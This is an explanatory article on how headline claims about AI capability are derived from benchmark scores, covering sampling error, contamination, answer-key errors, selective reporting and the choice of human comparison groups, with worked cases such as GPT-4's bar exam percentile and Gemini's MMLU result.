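# Headline numbers about AI capability: how they are made and how well they hold up

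## What a headline claim about AI capability is made of

A headline claim about AI capability is a short public statement that generalizes from a test result to what an AI system can do. Common forms include "expert-level", "PhD-level", "superhuman" and "in the top 10% of test-takers". Most of these claims are based on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where surveyors used a horizontal groove in a surface as a fixed reference for heights.

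Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that treating a benchmark score as evidence of capability is an inference, because it assumes some theory of what being capable at the task means. A headline claim adds further inferences, which are usually unstated.

### An invented example

Suppose a laboratory tests its new model on 200 chemistry questions and the model answers 160 (80%) correctly. Ten chemists average 70% on the same test, and a newspaper runs the headline "AI beats chemists". Even if nobody lied or miscounted, somebody had to choose each of the claim's five parts: the system and its settings, the task set, the scoring rule, the people compared, and the sentence that generalises from the result.

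"AI" in that headline refers to one version of one model, run in one particular way. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists settings that evaluators should record. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The settings include how randomly the model picks its words, how much it reasons before answering, which company's servers run it, and whether it has safeguards that make it refuse some questions. More reasoning generally raises scores and costs more, so the laboratory may have spent more to get its 160 than any ordinary subscriber would pay. A clumsy prompt, or safeguards that block questions about toxic compounds, could instead have made the model miss twenty questions that it would get right under better conditions. A reader who credits the 80% to "the model" assumes that the laboratory's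 settings match the ones that matter to that reader.

The task set is 200 questions meant to represent chemistry. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, distinguishes two things that such a score might describe: accuracy on the test questions themselves, and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure without making clear which they mean, but the uncertainty depends on it. The model got 160 of these 200 questions right on this run, which is a plain count. As an estimate for similar questions, the 80% has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of values statistically consistent with the measurement) from about 74% to 86%. The formula treats the 200 questions as independent random draws from the wider population, but people seldom assemble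 tests that way.

The estimate also assumes that the questions were new to the model. If the test questions or answers were in its training data, a problem called contamination, a chemistry test can end up measuring memory instead. Suppose that 50 of the 200 questions had been on a public website for years and the model had memorised all 50 answers. On the other 150 it scored 110, or 73%, not far above the chemists' average. Eriksson and colleagues describe a real check from 2023, in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from a coding-competition site if they dated from before 5 September 2021, but solved none of the later ones. The obvious remedy is to keep test data from developers, which NIST has done for a testing programme, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

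The scoring rule determines which answers count towards the 160. If each question offers four options, a person who knows no chemistry can expect to get 50 right by guessing. A single-attempt score is the share of tasks that a model solves with one try at each. If the laboratory allowed five tries and counted any success, a question that the model gets right half the time would be marked correct about 97% of the time. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case a chemist who is right loses the mark. A plain average weighs every question equally, so the score is 80% whether the 40 misses are scattered across the syllabus or are all 40 questions on how to synthesise a compound.

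The chemists' 70% is the human baseline, the score people got on the same tasks. The ten chemists who supplied it are the reference group. Treating them as chemists in general assumes that ten professors, ten first-year graduate students and ten retired industrial chemists would all have done about as well. The average also hides the spread. If two of the ten scored 90% and the other eight 65%, the average would still be 70%, but two chemists would have beaten the model. With that spread, the results would place the wider group's average only between roughly 62% and 78%, and only if the laboratory picked the ten at random. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, says developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and any important difference between the people's test and the model's.

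The headline then generalises the result. "AI beats chemists" doesn't give a number, a date or the name of a test. It is a generic, which is a present-tense generalisation without a word such as "some" or "most". *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested generic and more cautious wordings of 18 research findings on 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, and two chatbots. Laypeople judged the generic versions more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the chatbots rated them higher still. The findings came from psychology and biomedicine, so the result may not carry over exactly to sentences about AI. If it does, a researcher can write "AI beats chemists" to mean that one model did better on one test, while the public takes it to mean that most AI beats most chemists at most of chemistry. The chatbots'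 ratings matter because people increasingly learn about research from chatbot summaries.

### Who makes such claims, and why they want one number

Laboratories use benchmark scores to attract customers and investors, according to the studies that Eriksson and colleagues reviewed. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. But a developer who fears regulation has a reason to make a model underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, a practice known as sandbagging.

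Evaluators in universities, companies and government institutes need to rank models. A single number per model lets them do this immediately, and even critics of the practice concede that it is "easy and actionable". Journalists need headlines for readers who have never seen the test, and a comparison with people is the quickest way to give an unfamiliar score meaning. *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a 2024 Science News article by Ananya, collects some of the resulting phrases, including "near-human levels of comprehension".

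Officials have little time and often face a yes-or-no decision. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and every policy specialist raised the need for clear takeaways. The EU AI Act adds to this need because it gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and a legal category needs a threshold.

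The people who turn scores into claims about AI capability are mostly not the main audience for official guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the January 2026 notice of a draft guide, names technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI as the main audience, although the draft does cover how to report results. The International Network's guidance does not cover how to interpret them.

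### Four questions for any claim

Readers can assess any headline claim by asking whether someone else can reproduce the number, whether the comparison is fair, whether the number supports the claim's broader wording, and whether the claim is still current.

To reproduce the 160, a second team would need the questions, the answer key, the exact model version and its settings. Public records seldom include all of these. Reuel and colleagues gathered more than 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one basic setting, usually the maximum answer length or the "temperature", which controls randomness. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. A missing setting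 doesn't make a score wrong, and teams may have good reasons for using different set-ups, but without the settings outsiders can't tell a real disagreement from a difference in method.

A comparison between people and a model is fair if both took the same test under conditions that suit the claim. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put the same questions about images to 20 models and to people under four viewing conditions. Thirteen models outscored people who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, but only six outscored people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked. Even those people could not zoom in, and some small details in large pictures may have been impossible to make out on their screens, so their scores do not show the limit of human ability. Kang and colleagues also checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found no human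 baseline in 52 of them. In the chemistry example, the relevant conditions are whether the chemists had a time limit, whether they could consult reference works, and whether the model could search the web.

Whether the wider wording follows depends mostly on unstated assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the logic as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measured performance M of a set of models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. They break the inference into steps, each with its own conditions. For the chemistry model, the steps would go from these 200 questions to similar questions, then to other chemistry tests, and then to chemistry in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, since one failure can be enough to lose the conclusion. The step to chemistry in general depends on construct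 validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ananya quotes, said that a model that surpasses people on a benchmark named after a general ability has not necessarily surpassed them at that ability.

An argument can also fail when each of its steps is sound. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that evidence for two separate inferences is not yet evidence for the chain that combines them. One study might show that a model answers chemistry examination questions well, and another that chemists write better reports with a product built on the same model. The examination result does not support the finding about reports, although the shared word "chemistry" makes them look like parts of one argument. In a real case of an unsupported step, vendors advertised legal-research tools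 as free of hallucinations (invented or false content) based on how they had built them. A later evaluation measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A claim can pass all these checks and still be out of date, because laboratories replace their models and tests become saturated. A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer be used to distinguish them. If five later models score between 96% and 98% on the 200 chemistry questions, for example, the two-point gap between the best and the worst is smaller than its sampling error, which is a little over three points at the 95% level. The scores are then not enough to rank the best model above the worst, though they still show that all five do very well on such questions.

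In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the top five models on each of 60 language benchmarks and rated saturation high or very high on 29. Their index measures how close the top scores are relative to statistical noise, so scores on some of the 29 may have stalled well short of full marks. Keeping test data private to prevent contamination made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this, so the evidence is thin either way.

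Reports of failure also become outdated. Ananya described experiments in which GPT-4 and two predecessors got hardly any multiplications of four- and five-digit numbers right. Those results date from 2024 or earlier and don't show how well models released since then multiply.

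## How the score is produced

One model can have several true scores on the same test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported its results on that year's AIME, a 15-question exam that helps select students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. With one try at each problem, o1 averaged 11.1 correct answers. When OpenAI collected 64 answers to each problem and kept the most common one, the average rose to 12.5. When it collected 1,000 and used a trained scoring function to choose among them, o1 got 13.9. The announcement's opening sentence placed o1 among the top 500 students in the United States, based on the 13.9.

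All three scores are legitimate measurements, but they describe different systems. A user who gives o1 each problem once can expect a score of about 11.1, while the 13.9 comes from o1 combined with a scoring function and a thousand times as many answers. It is hard to say which score compares fairly with a student's, because a student submits one answer to each problem but may have tried several approaches first, though not a thousand in three hours.

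The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. With one try at each question, OpenAI's o1 scored 77.3% and o1-preview, an early version of the model, scored 73.3%. When the most common of 64 answers to each question was scored instead, o1-preview led 78.3% to 78.0%.

OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and gave it the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Like the human contestants, the model had ten hours to solve them, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. It generated many candidate programs for each problem, tested them and submitted the 50 most promising. It scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. Choosing the 50 at random would have earned 156 points on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above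 the threshold for a gold medal. With that many submissions, the model could rely on the olympiad's grading to find the correct programs, so the 362 reflects what it could eventually produce but is little evidence of whether it could tell its good programs from its bad ones.

A similar gap appears on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. In October 2025 Epoch AI, which built the test, ran GPT-5 on it 32 times. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that the model solved 29% of the problems with one try, 35% in at least one of two tries and 46% in at least one of 32. Lucky guesses can't explain the rise, because the answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions. The one-try score also depended on how much text the model was allowed to read and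 write. An earlier run with a tenth of that allowance scored 25%. But GPT-5 exceeded the smaller allowance on only 3% of the problems, so some of the four-point gain was probably chance.

### Sampling error

Chance affects scores more than most score tables suggest. A score of 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, using the formula from the chemistry example, so its 95% interval runs from about 71% to 83%.

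A comparison of two models has two such errors in it. The one-try gap between o1 and o1-preview on GPQA Diamond was 4 points, and if the errors were independent, the standard error of that gap would be about 4.3 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a sharper method for models that took the same questions, which is to compare them question by question. A question that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out. The standard error of the gap is then

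√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 · r · SE₁ · SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors and r is the correlation between their scores across questions. If r is 0.5, the standard error of the o1 gap falls to about 3.1 points. The interval still runs from −2 to +10, so these scores alone don't establish that o1 was better.

A long test can be less precise than its number of questions suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions at once. Miller found that the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points on DROP, while one that allowed for the grouping gave 1.34. Running the model several times reduces the noise from randomness in its answers, but not the noise from the choice of questions. In Miller's worked example, where difficulty is spread evenly, repeated runs can remove at most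 two-thirds of the variance.

Most reports still leave out error bars. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for calculating them, a 2-point gap on a test of a few thousand items is often small enough to be noise. Sometimes a single document gives two figures for the same result. The o1 announcement lists GPT-4o's average score on the AIME, with one try per problem, as 12% in the main text and 9.3% in the appendix.

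### Selective submission

A developer who can test many times and publish only one result will tend to publish a score raised by luck. Singh, Nan and colleagues studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), using Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players from their games. It also let some companies test unreleased models privately, with no obligation to publish the results. The researchers counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models in 2025.

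To test how much luck alone could affect a rating, researchers entered two identical copies of a small model under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference is ordinary noise. Anyone allowed to keep only the higher rating would benefit from that noise. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the best would on average score about two standard errors, or about 20 points, above the true rating.

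Meta's variants presumably differed, and a developer has to choose one to release. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1059 and 1097. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions. Further votes after release should shrink a lead that came only from luck, but they would not remove the advantage of having picked the version that Arena's users prefer. Training on Arena data can also produce that advantage. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a test built to resemble Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and the result of their experiment with identical copies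 doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Cohere.

### Errors in the answer key

Unlike most of the distortions described so far, a wrong answer key usually lowers a model's score, because the model loses the mark when it solves the problem correctly.

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of errors in benchmark problems. More than 60 mathematicians contributed problems, and other experts reviewed each one. After second reviews of a random sample, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) estimated in *FrontierMath* that about 1 problem in 20 had an error. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and allowed for 10% to be cautious. AI models then became good enough to help with the checking. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a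 full human review would follow. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the final figure, which is that 42% of the original 350 problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 338.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called the errors "small but critical". After the correction, all models' scores rose and their ranking changed little. Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, scored 87% on the main set (Tiers 1–3) and 88% on Tier 4, the hardest problems.

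The correction also suggests that faulty problems probably account for much of what looked like a limit of the models in older results. By October 2025, various models had between them solved 57% of the main set at least once, and Epoch estimated that about 20% of FrontierMath was probably out of reach for the models of the day. It now appears that 128 of the 300 main problems were faulty, which leaves 57% sound. The solved problems weren't necessarily the sound ones, since a model can sometimes guess the intended question behind a misprinted problem.

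Some of these faults were in the public sample problems. In a discussion of the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the person who wrote the first sample problem confirmed that its statement had contained a formula that made no sense. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that the printed version of another sample differed from the problem its author intended, and that several models had been answering the printed version correctly.

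Benchmarks other than FrontierMath also have faults. Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of academic knowledge, has disputed answers. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, read each task's instructions along with its official answer or grading code, and rated any faults it found. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks for at least one major fault, one that makes the task impossible to solve as set, and another 15.1% for minor faults only. Mathematics had the lowest rate of major faults, at 13%, and safety tests had the highest, at 42%.

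The AI auditor also makes mistakes. People who checked 56 of the major faults it reported fully agreed with 73% of them and at least partly agreed with 91%. Scaling the 25.7% down by the stricter figure gives about 19%, but this is a rough guess because the checked faults all came from 12 prominent benchmarks. Given recordings of past attempts, the auditor found only 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had identified independently. Removing the tasks it flagged raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. It also changed some rankings, whereas the FrontierMath correction left rankings mostly unchanged.

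### Contamination and SWE-bench Verified

For about 18 months, SWE-bench Verified was the standard measure of whether a model can do a programmer's work. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in an open-source Python project, and the model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, with three engineers reviewing each of 1,699 candidate tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

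One is faulty grading. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers examined each. They found serious faults in 59.4%. That is 82 of the test's 500 tasks, or 16%, plus any faulty ones among the other 362. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole test because OpenAI had picked tasks that a model struggled with. In one task, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. If 16% of the tasks are close to impossible, honest scores should level off at around 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

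The other reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter, `edit_only`, that was not specified in the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later release of the software. A programmer who knew the project well might have remembered it too. OpenAI then looked for plainer signs of memorised answers by using GPT-5 to question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the task text for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only the task's identification code.

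These transcripts are strong evidence that all three companies' models had trained on some of the material. They are weaker evidence for OpenAI's conclusion that gains on the test increasingly reflect exposure to it, because OpenAI gave no estimate of how many tasks were affected or how many points the exposure added.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later audited this one too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If so, a model that scored 80.3% passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of them have tests so lax that an incomplete fix can pass, so the faults in this benchmark raise scores as well as lower them.

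A developer's access to a test's questions doesn't always make a detectable difference to its scores. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath became public only in December 2024, on the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns 300 of the problems and can see the solutions to all but 50 of them, which Epoch holds back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with only 20 problems held back on Tier 4, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

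### Self-reported scores and independent re-runs

Most scores for leading models come from the companies that made them, and independent checks follow weeks or months later, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026). To test whether these scores were inflated, Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond itself on one model from each of eight developers.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's re-run (%) | Standard error of re-run |
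|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare. Seven developers reported their own scores, and six of those scores were higher than Epoch's. Mistral had published no score, so its figure comes from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. On average, the seven self-reported scores were about one point above Epoch's, a difference that could also be due to chance. The check is evidence against large exaggerations, but with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, Epoch would have missed a three-point inflation in any of these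 models. The check also covers only one test, which is multiple-choice and so leaves less room than most for differences in set-up.

The gaps were large on FrontierMath, which leaves more room for them. OpenAI announced a score of just over 25% for o3 in December 2024, when most rival models scored around 2%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch offers three possible explanations: OpenAI may have used more powerful supporting software, allowed more computing per problem, or run a different subset of 180 problems, where Epoch used 290.

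The o3 that OpenAI released to customers was also a different model from the one it had shown in December, and it ran with less computing power. OpenAI confirmed both points to the organisers of ARC-AGI, a test made up of abstract puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the December version scored 76% on the first edition of the puzzles, or 88% with the limits on computing lifted. The released version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium.

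Evaluators also have to decide what to do when a model returns no answer. Epoch AI retried Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed requests at least ten times, then marked the 21 problems that still had no answer as wrong. Those problems made up 7% of the test, and the model scored only 10%, so connection trouble may have lowered its score considerably. ARC Prize had the same problem with o3 on its high setting, which returned answers to only 37 of 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%. The answers that came back first were also for the easier puzzles, so ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

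## Which people the model is compared with

The same answers can give a model very different percentiles, depending on which people it is compared with. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) said that GPT-4 passed a simulated US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, with a score "in the top 10% of test takers". That score is below the median among candidates who pass the real exam.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

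The Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states share, has 200 multiple-choice questions and a set of essays, and examiners scale each half to 200 points. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on multiple choice and 140 on the essays. Katz, Bommarito and Gao, who ran the simulation with a legal AI company, put the total at about 297 in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*. Both totals are well above the pass mark, which is 270 in most states that use the exam.

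The paper's main claim was that GPT-4 passed the bar exam. A footnote in an early draft noted that its score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting. Journalists reported the percentile, as in ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*. Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from the university where Katz teaches, presented the result as proof that AI can perform complex legal tasks as well as people or better.

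The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile, although it documented most of the others in its report. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a chart that matched the figure. The one that does is for the February 2019 Illinois bar exam, where a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. On the latest July chart that Illinois had published, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

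February candidates score lower because most of them failed the bar exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam. Repeaters pass much less often than first-time candidates (35% against 62% in February 2023). The median February score is about 18 points below the July median.

July candidates include repeaters too, about 23% nationally, so Martínez also estimated where GPT-4 would stand among first-time candidates. Their average on the multiple-choice half is 143.8. Examiners scale the essays to match, so Martínez doubled this to get an average total of μ = 287.6. For the spread, Martínez assumed that totals follow a normal curve and used New York's pass rate. If a known share of candidates score below the pass mark x, the standard deviation is

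σ = (x − μ) / z,

where z is the point on the standard normal curve with that share below it. Martínez's tables imply a σ of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which puts it ahead of about 62% of first-time candidates. About 31% of them score below 270 and fail. That leaves 69% who pass, and GPT-4 beat 31 of every 69 of these, or 45%. (The article's abstract gives 48%, which is the value in its tables for a score of 300.)

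| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4 would have needed about 340 points, 42 more than it got, to reach the 90th percentile among those who passed. The prompt also affects the result. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice half, GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with a detailed prompt that included worked examples. Those scores correspond to the 64th and 87th percentiles among first-time candidates. The choice of comparison group makes a slightly bigger difference than this on that half and a much bigger one on the whole exam.

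Martínez's estimates have weaknesses too. The spread of first-time scores isn't public, so Martínez estimated it from one state's pass rate, and the Illinois charts predate Illinois's switch to the Uniform Bar Exam. The 15th percentile for essays is probably too low. To approximate the group that passed, Martínez dropped everyone who scored below 135 on the essays. Some of those people pass anyway by doing well on multiple choice, and leaving them out lowers GPT-4's percentile because it beat all of them on the essays. The multiple-choice figure is too low for the same reason, although Martínez expected such errors to cancel out between the two halves of the exam.

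The essay score itself is also uncertain. Katz and colleagues graded the essays themselves by comparing them with good answers that Maryland had published. They reported no formal rubric and no training in bar exam grading. Independent lawyers who graded blinded samples gave the same marks or higher. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later study of legal AI, accepts Martínez's percentiles but also objects that only GPT-4's best essays were published.

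Katz and colleagues concede that such grading varies, but argue that with several reviewers an error large enough to turn the pass into a fail is unlikely. This is convincing for the pass, which had 28 points to spare, but less so for the percentile. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, they would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th. The improvement over GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, remains large when both models are compared with first-time candidates. Martínez's figures show a rise from the 2nd percentile to the 62nd, while OpenAI reported a rise from the 10th to the 90th.

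The right comparison group depends on the claim. If a model is said to be in the "top 10% of test-takers", it should be compared with everyone who sits the exam in a year, including repeaters. Showing that it is "better than most lawyers" requires a comparison at least with people who passed, though they are an imperfect stand-in for lawyers, partly because candidates have little reason to aim far above the pass mark.

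The bar exam result was one of 34 in OpenAI's table. GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, but only the 54th on the writing part. On AP English Literature, an exam for high-school students, it scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles.

Some percentiles understate what a model can do. GPT-4 got the top mark on AP Biology, which OpenAI plotted as the 85th percentile because 15% of candidates get that mark. Google's *Gemini* (2023) estimates that AlphaCode 2, a programming system, did better than 85% of entrants in 12 contests on the website Codeforces. People who enter programming contests are presumably better at these problems than most programmers, so AlphaCode 2 would rank higher among programmers in general.

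### Estimated and assumed baselines

All the percentiles above are based on people who sat an exam, but the best-known "human expert" score in AI does not come from experts taking the test.

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, with 14,079 questions in its test portion. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, gave two human figures for it. They measured a score of 34.5% for workers without special training, hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, where guessing would get 25%. They also estimated that experts would get 89.8%. For subjects that draw on real exams, they based this estimate on the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which is about 87% on the US medical licensing exams. Where they had no such data, they made "an educated guess".

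The 89.8% estimate of expert performance on MMLU combines a top medical candidate on the medical questions, a top law candidate on the legal ones and so on. No individual could be that expert, so the estimate is a demanding standard, but it is also approximate. In December 2023, *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced that Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90.0% and was "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". That claim depends on the estimate being accurate to a fraction of a point.

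Gemini's exact score was 90.04%, 0.24 points above the expert figure of 89.8%. With 14,079 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 0.25 points, so the lead would be within sampling error even if the expert figure were exact. If half of the questions were in subjects where Hendrycks and colleagues had guessed, and their guesses were one point too low, the expert figure would be 90.3%, which is higher than Gemini's score.

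Google's technical report said that the test's creators had "gauged" expert performance at 89.8%. Google's product page omitted that caution and listed 89.8% as "Human expert" below Gemini's 90.0%. New Atlas repeated both numbers and added, "That's experts, not the average human."

The claim also depended on an unusual way of prompting the model. With the usual method, which puts five example questions with answers in the prompt, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, six points below the expert figure and also below GPT-4's 86.4%. For the 90.04% score, Gemini wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough of these attempts reached the same answer, that answer was used; otherwise, the answer Gemini gave without written reasoning was used. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

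Most of the gain came from the rule for switching between the two kinds of answer. Gemini scored 84.0% with direct answers alone and 85.0% with 32 separate lines of reasoning but no switching rule. GPT-4 scored 87.3% with the full method, so Gemini led under the new method but trailed under the old. The product page compared Gemini's score under the new method with GPT-4's under the old, with a note that the prompting differed.

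GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, so a model would have "outperformed humans" three years before Gemini if the comparison group had been the workers whose scores were measured. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2024 the leading models scored around 90% on tests such as MMLU, close to Gemini's score. The expert figure used for comparison is still an estimate.

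Some human baselines are assumptions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) compares the best AI systems with people in a chart. It puts the human score at 100% for one set of office tasks and one set of household tasks, because the task designers chose things that people routinely do. People make mistakes on routine tasks, so the true human score is probably lower and the gap between AI and people smaller than the chart shows.

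Measured baselines can also be less comparable than they look. The 424 online workers in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) could consult other AI tools but not rely on them exclusively, so their human baseline may include some AI ability. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of experiments, has a more specialised baseline, as about 74% of its participants have doctorates and its organisers matched each person's field to the questions.

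*TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in choosing and interpreting experiments, used 24 experienced researchers. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt became the "expert baseline". This is a higher standard than a typical expert's work. If a model and two experts were equally good and each made one attempt, the model would come first only a third of the time.

### "Human-level", "expert-level" and "superhuman"

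Taken literally, "human-level" compares a model with people in general, "expert-level" with trained practitioners and "superhuman" with the best people, but the terms are used more loosely in practice. OpenAI described GPT-4's exam results as "human-level performance", although the people in the comparison were exam candidates, many of them law graduates or applicants to graduate school. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises definitions of artificial general intelligence for the same vagueness. If a definition requires only performance above the human level, anyone claiming to have met it can choose a convenient group of humans for the comparison.

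In chess, IBM's Deep Blue played the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) showed in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that in tests of language understanding, "superhuman" came to mean something much weaker than beating the best human. They examined SuperGLUE, a group of ten English-language tasks. The best systems outscored people on six of them, but the people were mostly online workers, and several differences in the testing worked against them.

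Most of these workers answered only a small sample of the questions, while the systems answered all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% comes from 100 questions, or 3% of the test. That score has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best system's lead of 3.4 points could be due to chance.

Workers' pay, where known, ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the lowest rate, for a reading task called ReCoRD, contributed to the workers' poor performance on it. Some official answers were also wrong. According to one passage, shower gel is perfectly acceptable for washing hair, but the official answer to whether it is bad for your hair is "true". A system may learn such quirks from training on thousands of similar examples, while even a careful reader who hasn't seen those examples has no way to learn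 them.

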